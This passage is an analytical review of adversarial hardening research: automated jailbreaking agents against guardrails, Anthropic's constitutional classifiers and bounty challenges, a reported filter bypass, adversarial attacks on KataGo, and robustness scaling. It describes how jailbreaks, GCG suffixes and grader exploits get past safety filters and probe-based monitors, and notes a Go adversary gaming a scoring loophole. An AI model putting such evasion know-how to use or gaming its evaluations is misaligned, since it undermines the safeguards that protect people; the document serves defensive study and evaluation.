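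The risk report is best treated as a second account of the RvB experiment, rather than a replication, until the laboratory publishes results for each model. It names four models for the agents (GPT-5.2, Qwen3-max, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) and concludes that the method consistently beat the cooperative baseline across them, but Liu and colleagues give no separate results for any model. They repeat the original figures of 80%, 90%, 60% against zero, and an 18% saving in tokens. Experiments with four models are unlikely to produce the same figures as the original experiment with one.

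In the experiment on the pharmacy application, AI agents harden ordinary software, where success is easier to judge than in an AI system. Only the guardrail experiment provides evidence on hardening AI.

### A jailbreaking agent against written rules

In the guardrail experiment, the blue team protects Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Huang and colleagues chose it because its safety training was relatively weak, which makes changes in the guardrail easier to see. The guardrail is built on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reads each incoming prompt and decides whether to block it under a list of written rules. Some commercial systems use a trained filter instead of these rules.

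The red team starts from harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. For each request, DeepSeek-V3 proposes a strategy for disguising it. Qwen3-32B writes an attack prompt using that strategy, then judges whether the target's answer served the harmful purpose. The red team can try ten prompts per strategy and refine the strategy over three rounds, for a maximum of 30 attempts per request.

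After the red team finishes, GPT-4o-mini reads the successful jailbreaks, looks for what they have in common and adds more general rules to the list. To guard against over-refusal, DeepSeek-V3 writes three harmless prompts for each harmful one, and the blue team checks that the updated guardrail lets the harmless ones through. The red team then attacks again, and Huang and colleagues ran four of these rounds.

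Here the defence success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the red team fails to find any working jailbreak. It rose from 0% at first to 45% in the final round, after three rounds of repairs. The test is demanding, since one success in up to 30 attempts counts as a breach and the model behind the guardrail was weak by design. Even so, a guardrail that still fails on 55% of harmful requests is not hardened, and the abstract's claim that the blue team learned "fundamental defensive principles" seems too strong.

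On the other hand, some of the 55% may not have been harmful, because the judge was automated and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such judges raise false alarms.

The average number of attempts per successful jailbreak rose from 1.50 to 11.09. This average excludes requests on which the red team used up its attempts and failed, so it understates how much harder jailbreaking became.

Huang and colleagues' own cost figures make it hard to accept their suggestion that further exploitation becomes "computationally prohibitive". At ordinary commercial prices, attack and repair on every request in the fourth round cost an estimated $4.31. By the Microsoft red team's test of cost against gain, a sevenfold increase from such a low starting cost achieves little. The low price is more helpful to defenders, because all four rounds together cost about $11 and a developer could afford to run many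 more.

### Old attacks, unseen attacks and harmless prompts

RvB tests each updated guardrail against the jailbreaks that succeeded in earlier rounds, a check that none of the official guidance includes. Later versions blocked more of these attacks than earlier versions did. New rules can undo old ones when a language model has to interpret a growing list, but that did not happen here.

In each round, the red team attacks the rules from the previous round, so the final set of rules was never tested against new attacks, only against old jailbreaks and fixed prompts from other benchmarks.

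As a kind of held-out test, Huang and colleagues ran the initial and final guardrails on 100 prompts drawn at random from those four benchmarks, which the blue team had not used. The share blocked rose from 96% to 99% on JailbreakBench, and the final guardrail blocked everything on AdvBench. They take this as evidence of strong generalisation, but the initial guardrail left little room for improvement. It blocked nearly all of these fixed prompts but none of the requests in the initial rounds, when the red team could revise its attack. A developer who relied on JailbreakBench alone would have thought the initial guardrail needed little more work.

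The false positive rate stayed close to zero, which is encouraging. But according to their definitions, Huang and colleagues measured it on the same harmless prompts that the blue team used to check its rules, all written by one language model. Real users' prompts are less tidy, so a test on real conversations would have been more convincing, like the email contest's test on real workplace messages.

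### Does the attacker's uncertainty always fall?

Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the loop should work. At the start of round $k$, the red team holds a belief $b_k$, which gives a probability to each strategy the blue team might be using. It chooses the attack with the highest expected payoff, observes how the system has changed, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain a belief is. It is zero when the attacker is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The theory's main claim is that entropy never rises from one round to the next:

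$$H(b_{k+1}) \le H(b_k)$$

This holds on average but not in every round. Suppose there are two possible strategies. Under strategy A, the blue team patches only the line in the attack log, while under strategy B it fixes every similar line in the application. The red team is 90% confident of A. It then discovers that a flaw it never reported has also disappeared. Let the probability of this discovery be 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. Bayes' rule gives:

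$$b_{k+1}(A) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The red team used to be fairly sure and now has no idea which strategy it faces. In bits, the entropy has risen:

$$H(b_k) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47, \qquad H(b_{k+1}) = 1$$

The surprise had only an 18% chance of happening. In the other 82% of cases the unreported flaw is still there, the red team becomes almost 99% confident of A, and entropy drops to about 0.10 bits. The average over both outcomes is $0.18 \times 1 + 0.82 \times 0.095 \approx 0.26$ bits, which is indeed lower than 0.47. Huang and colleagues base their inequality on the fact that mutual information is never negative. But mutual information is itself an average over everything the attacker might observe, so the correct conclusion is:

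$$\mathbb{E}[H(b_{k+1})] \le H(b_k)$$

The error does not affect the experimental results, because neither experiment measured beliefs. The agents keep no memory between rounds, and Huang and colleagues treat an encounter with the patched system as equivalent to a Bayesian update. This assumes that each repair only removes options from the attacker, but a bad patch can introduce a new flaw.

Even the corrected inequality would not show that a system is becoming safer, because it concerns the attacker's uncertainty about the blue team's strategy. An attacker can be quite certain about a system that has many vulnerabilities, and a defender would often prefer the attacker to be more uncertain.

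The theory also predicts trial and error in early rounds and precise attacks later. In the guardrail experiment, the red team succeeded within one or two attempts at first but needed about eleven by the end. This increase doesn't clearly fit the prediction that attacks become more precise, though a harder target could explain it.

Huang and colleagues describe the loop as converging towards a "practical equilibrium" between attack and defence. Both defence rates were still rising when the experiments ended, so the results do not show where they would settle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the underlying models reason, that they tested a limited set of web vulnerabilities, and that taking turns simplifies real security work, where attackers do not wait.

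### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had already run a much larger test of automated repair in August 2025, the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching for flaws in widely used open-source programs written in C and Java and trying to patch them. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

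According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a competition task cost about $152.

The competition's 68% (43 out of 63) is lower than RvB's 90%, but the competition was much harder because its systems had to search 54 million lines of code, while RvB's agents worked on one small application. The competition's figures also combine the results of seven systems, so no single team did as well as the totals.

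Its scoring is the more useful comparison. A patch earned three to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, on the reasoning that a fix saves a developer more work. A patch had to remove the flaw and preserve the program's functions. In the semifinal, a team had to submit its own proof of a flaw along with the patch, which penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to fairness, but it also made the test stronger, because a patch had to withstand attacks its author had never seen.

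RvB could adopt this approach by having several red agents, running on different models, attack the same application while the blue team sees the logs of only some of them. Unlike RvB, the competition had no next round in which teams attacked each other's repaired programs, so a patch that stopped every known attack but opened a new hole might have gone unnoticed.

### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

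Outside competitions, repairs come much more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629.

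VulnCheck (2026) is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since then. Citing the same review, Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

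KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reconciles the figures. Maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws, and 217 of those were marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the sharpness of its criticism. The count of 629 is the better measure of how many repairs exist, but it is only about 12% of the flaws reported, and it doesn't measure whether the patches are sound. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched once a patch has landed after the report, and does not require anyone to attack the new version.

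Part of the gap is delay, which Anthropic attributes to the long time it takes to create patches, and many of the reports are recent. The rest is due to the human work of judging and repairing flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic says this review limits the rate of disclosure. It has therefore sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

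That leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, according to Poireault.

In an open-source project, a maintainer has to believe the report, check the patch and release it, so better automated attacks mainly add to the queue of reports awaiting review. RvB avoided this bottleneck because its blue agent could directly patch an application that nobody was using. A company running a guardrail can change its own rules the same day, but someone still has to find out which harmless requests the new rules block.

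## Anthropic: filters updated after new jailbreaks

RvB's blue team repaired its guardrail by adding written rules to a list. Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters that are themselves trained language models, and retrains the filters when someone finds a new jailbreak. Claude's own weights don't change, so a repair can't make Claude worse at other work, though it can block requests that Claude would have answered well. Anthropic has run most of the hardening loop this way on commercial products, but people still find most of the attacks and decide what the filters should allow.

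### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even very good defences within hours of their release. They therefore proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through, and concentrating on noticing them and quickly blocking others of the same kind.

To repair the filter after a single successful jailbreak, a language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, making about 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer then trains a filter on a mix of these imitations and harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before the main model processes it.

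Peng and colleagues tested this with six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, all guarded by the same small filter. They tested the updated filter on new attacks of the same kinds used to update it, and on altered versions that were not used, to simulate an attacker who modifies an old attack after the filter is updated. The harmful requests in the training attacks differed from those in the test attacks. Updating the filter from one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar kinds of attack and more than 15 on the altered versions.

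Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained with the full set of imitations. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on attacks of the kind already seen, but its performance fell much more on the variants than the filter's did.

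The unseen variants were still static attacks. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably helped to draw the harmless training prompts from the same public collection as the test prompts.

Anthropic later ran a harder test, described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It split about 16,000 prompts from human red teamers by date, trained a filter on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence because real attackers wrote the later prompts, so researchers didn't have to guess what a variant would look like. But the attackers were targeting the old filter, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one. False positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

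### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds the filters in the first place.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the one for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, and answers to them.
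3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents further attacks.
4. Anthropic trains two filters on the results, along with harmless material from contractors. The input filter reads the user's prompt. The output filter rescores Claude's answer after every token and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

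To cover a new kind of harm, the developer edits the rules and repeats the other steps. The permitted categories are meant to limit over-refusal by training the filter to recognize harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Contestants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far from a usable product and its resistance is much less impressive.

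Anthropic then expanded the rules on harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the filters on a smaller model. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. The filters increased compute use by 23.7%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These are good results, but they come from a static test, and the bounty hunters had attacked a different, far stricter system.

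A public challenge in February 2025 supplied some of the missing evidence. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 of them got past at least the first. Together they spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions until the sixth day. By the end of the seventh, four participants had done so, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

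Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged all week, so the challenge measured how long one version would last without repairs. An automated grader also told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not easily know. Both conditions favoured the attackers. However, Anthropic says the filters it later put into production were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat.

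### One filter for both sides of a conversation

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. A harmful answer can look harmless when a filter checks it without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt and answer together. Red teamers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often, but the new filter cost 50% more to run.

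To reduce computing costs, Anthropic put a filter that uses little computing in front of one that uses more. The first filter screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. It can be very sensitive because a false alarm at this stage wastes some computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. As Claude processes each token $t$, it produces a long list of internal numbers, $\psi_t$, called activations. The probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

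$$z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and a higher score $z_t$ means that the exchange looks more harmful. The probe costs almost nothing because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. When the smoothed score crosses a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a larger filter reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

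$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The two filters work better together than either does alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. But a probe reads the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic presumably has to train a new probe whenever it replaces that model. The repair still doesn't change Claude's weights, but the filter now partly depends on them.

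The table compares the four designs. A high-risk finding is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
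| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers made so few high-risk findings. If the final design were exactly as weak as the first, about 3.7 such findings would be expected in 198,000 queries, and the chance of getting one or none would be about 12%, assuming the findings are independent. If it were as weak as the exchange classifier, that chance would be nearly even. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between campaigns. The later designs seem likely to be more robust than the first, but the data aren't enough to rank them against each other.

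The size of the drop in over-refusal depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against Anthropic's later version of the old design, shown in the first row of the table. The two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest attackers could do.

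### Bounty hunters and government testers

Anthropic has kept paying for attacks, offering $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in May 2025 and up to $35,000 in a later campaign. It estimated that a skilled red teamer who needed 50 hours to win the top prize in May would have earned $520 an hour. It later gave participants practice questions with the marking scheme and shifted the rewards towards attacks that work on many questions.

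The bounties have also exposed faults outside the filters. In the first programme, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a response, which made one entry look like a universal jailbreak. The highest-scoring reports in that programme mostly exploited the automated grader, so they contained less useful information than their scores indicated.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, also test the filters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they attacked several versions before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them far better access than an ordinary attacker has: unprotected models to practise on, internal design documents, a list of known weaknesses,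 and the filters' live scores.

Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the whole filter system, because a patch for that attack would have left related ones open. The testers also built software that turned a mediocre jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve the filters when it published the post in September 2025. This search for new attacks is more serious than the official guidance requires. However, Anthropic published no success rates from before and after these repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much each helped.

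### How long a repair takes

According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, training a new filter on imitations of an attack takes 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it takes one or two hours. Putting it into production can add days. Anthropic says it can often finish such an adjustment in one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need weeks or months of work on a new defence.

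The automated steps are already fast, so automating training further would save little time. Most of the time is spent noticing the attack, judging how serious it is, choosing between a patch and a redesign, and releasing the result.

Anthropic was under much more pressure when it repaired its filters in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a general-access model with strong filters against misuse in hacking. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. It trained a new filter, and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Most of that time presumably went on review and discussions with the government, but Anthropic's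 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not break it down.

The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic gave no comparable figure for new attacks. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the bypass had exposed only ordinary defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, many programmers now face more false alarms in order to block a bypass of little value to attackers.

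The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. People may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A shared scale would help companies decide what to fix first, but it does not cover how to test the fix.

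### Loosening a filter that blocks too much

Updates can also loosen a filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it was not confident that a narrower filter would be robust. Users who asked about their lab results could be switched to a less capable model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, retrained the filter and checked it again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these switches in its tests.

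Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't give an attack success rate. This omission is important because a looser filter needs testing against new attacks at least as much as a tighter one. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked for ordinary users.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the hacking filters because the model is better at hacking. A wider margin means blocking more requests that are probably harmless, but the updated filters still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They trigger more often than the filters on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, though this does not rule out less severe ones.

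### Attacks that nobody notices in time

The filters cover only the kinds of harm that Anthropic has chosen. When it introduced the weapons filters in 2025, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or address unrelated problems. It has since added filters for hacking, but these do not cover most fraud and scams.

Within the chosen categories, Anthropic can start a repair only after somebody notices an attack. Besides offering bounties, it uses slower, more powerful filters to search for jailbreaks after the fact, and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret could evade all of these methods for a while.

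That delay matters more when an attacker can do harm quickly. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious damage. In defense of its weapons filters, Anthropic argues that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, so a novice relying on them would be interrupted repeatedly.

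This argument is reasonable but has a gap, which Anthropic partly concedes. Someone might get a complete plan from the model in a day and carry it out over the following months without further help. The argument is weaker still for hacking, where one conversation could produce a working exploit. The first attacker would still have the code even if Anthropic retrained the filter the next morning and stopped the next one.

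## Nine rounds of adversarial training in a Go-playing program

Anthropic repairs its filters whenever someone finds a serious jailbreak, but its record can't show whether attackers will eventually run out of new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested this question on a much simpler system, a program that plays the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked and retrained the program for nine rounds, then checked whether a new attacker could still beat it.

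Go should favour the defender. A player can only place a stone or pass, so an attacker has far fewer options than someone writing an email. Ordinary opponents are also trying to win, so resisting attack should not conflict with playing well. The rules determine the winner, so an attacker has no automated judge to fool.

(Even so, one adversary found a loophole in training. It learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues closed the loophole by counting those games as losses for the adversary.)

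### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the study. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With just 64 visits, the December 2023 version had an estimated rating higher than any human had reached.

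Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) had trained an adversary that beat an earlier version of KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in 72% when it used ten million. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. A player can escape the trap by capturing the small group before losing the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time.

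### How the nine rounds worked

The researchers call the program under attack the victim. They started with the original KataGo, $v_0$, and the adversary that beat it, $a_0$. In round $n$ they did two things:

1. They trained a new victim, $v_n$, from the previous one. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, $a_{n-1}$, and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
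2. They trained a new adversary, $a_n$, from the previous one by having it play a frozen copy of $v_n$. The adversary could query the victim's network about any position, which helped it predict replies, but it could not see the weights. They usually gave the victim little search at first and more as the adversary improved. Training ended when the adversary won most games at a chosen search level, or when it had used up its share of the computing budget.

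The researchers did not retrain $v_9$ against $a_9$, so games between the two test the last round of adversarial training against a new attack. They also trained two separate adversaries against $v_9$, named "atari" and "stall". Neither had played any of the victims from $v_1$ to $v_8$, so they better represent an outside attacker who faces only the final program.

### Old attackers and new ones

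At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably in part because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. But the victims rarely won every game, and they remained vulnerable when they used very little search.

New adversaries did far better. The table gives their win rates at the main search levels and results for two other defences. The last column compares the computing used to train the adversary with that used to train the victim, counting the training of the earlier programs each was developed from. A dash marks a combination the table omits.

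| Victim | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's computing, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_9$, after nine rounds | $a_9$ | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| $v_9$ | "atari" | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| $v_9$ | "stall" | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "continuous" | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "big" | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
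| Transformer version | Retrained cyclic adversary | – | – | 78% | 467% |

So $v_9$ could beat every adversary it had already played, but it lost 42% of its games to the next one, even when it used 65,536 visits per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, also says the robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

Still, an outsider with a modest budget would have had a much harder time beating $v_9$ than the unrepaired program, provided that $v_9$ searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the atari and stall adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games against $v_9$, while the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired program. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the atari and stall adversaries would have won more with longer training. The original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's computing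 on one graphics chip, here an Nvidia V100) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search levels.

In the middle rounds, a low attack success rate was a poor guide to when to stop training. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims at 16 visits or more, but $a_9$ later beat all the earlier victims, even at 4,096 visits. The victims in those three rounds had probably just faced weak adversaries whose training had got stuck, meaning that the search for the worst-case attack in the adversarial training objective had failed. A developer watching the attack success rate might have wrongly concluded after round six that the program was nearly secure. The same doubt applies to GPT-Red's falling success rates across OpenAI's model releases, unless other evidence shows that the attacker remained strong.

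The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, $v_9$ was about 107 points weaker than the original KataGo on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and lost to it in 66% of games. It was still far stronger than any human, so the drop mattered little in Go.

### What attack and defence cost

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the nine victims.

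The 282 days cover only learning to beat an adversary that already exists. A defender running the whole loop also has to find the attacks, while an outside attacker needs only one strategy that works. Including KataGo's original training and all the adversaries used along the way, $v_9$ took about 28,300 GPU-days to produce, compared with about 1,400 for the atari adversary.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that one route to a robust program is a cheaper way to find varied attacks, which would allow many more rounds for the same money. They also acknowledge some waste, including about 420 GPU-days that a better training schedule in round four would probably have saved.

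### Hand-made positions and a different network

Wu had been running his own hardening loop on the public version of KataGo. From December 2022, a small fraction of its training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) began from hand-picked positions that showed the ring trap. Over several months, KataGo learned to defend well against the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the "continuous" adversary, which won with a different version of the ring, and the "gift" adversary, which used a new trick. The gift adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones so that it can capture one in return. But that capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

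Wu added positions from both adversaries to the training data in February 2024. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But after 293 more GPU-days of training, an adversary that builds larger rings won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits, a weakness that replaying the old attacks would not have revealed.

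People could use some of these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the big adversary's games and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, without computer help during play. The continuous adversary's attack was harder to copy and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

The last defence was to train a Go program based on a transformer instead of a convolutional network, the type KataGo used at the time. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points more directly. At its highest search setting, the new program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

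It was also vulnerable to the ring attack. The original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without having trained against it, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained version's total training, including the original adversary's, took more than four times as much compute as its victim's. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect KataGo's self-play training, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

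### Why the repairs did not generalise

A person who understands one ring trap can avoid nearly all of them. The successive adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and each variation was apparently a new problem for KataGo.

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, how firmly their stones connect, whether the inner group can survive, and many other ways, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Rings rarely arise when KataGo plays against itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. An adversary tends to settle on one or two weaknesses that work and never finds the rest. If this is right, each round of training fixes a small fraction of the weaknesses, and the next adversary can exploit similar ones that remain.

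The weakness seems to have persisted after the study. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but the post reports no test against trained adversaries, which would be worthwhile given the earlier transformer's losses.

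### Does adversarial training get easier with larger models?

Some of the same researchers studied repeated adversarial training on language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models of many sizes into classifiers, such as spam detectors, so success was again easy to judge. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to improve them step by step. In each round, the team attacked 200 examples, added the altered texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from unaltered text.

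Repeated adversarial training worked better on these language models than in Go. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. The attacks were new and aimed at the retrained model, but they still consisted of ten tokens in the same place. When the tokens appeared near the end of the prompt instead, large models kept most of their resistance and small models kept much less. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning of the prompt.

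Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing in total. To compare the two sides, let $D$ be the computing spent on defence and $A$ the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow:

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

Doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$, which is less than two at every model size tested, so an attacker who also doubles their compute gains ground. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. That extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested, and the slope was worse for the defender when the attack was new.

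In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the same data under a preregistered plan. For spam classifiers, the compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of weights in the model. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute for defence. Original training compute grew in proportion to $N$, so defence compute as a share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

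This is good news for defenders, but the growth may have looked too slow because the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The largest model also had only 2.6 billion weights. The result depends on a strong red team as well. When the models trained against random tokens instead of GCG, none reached the 10% target with any amount of compute measured.

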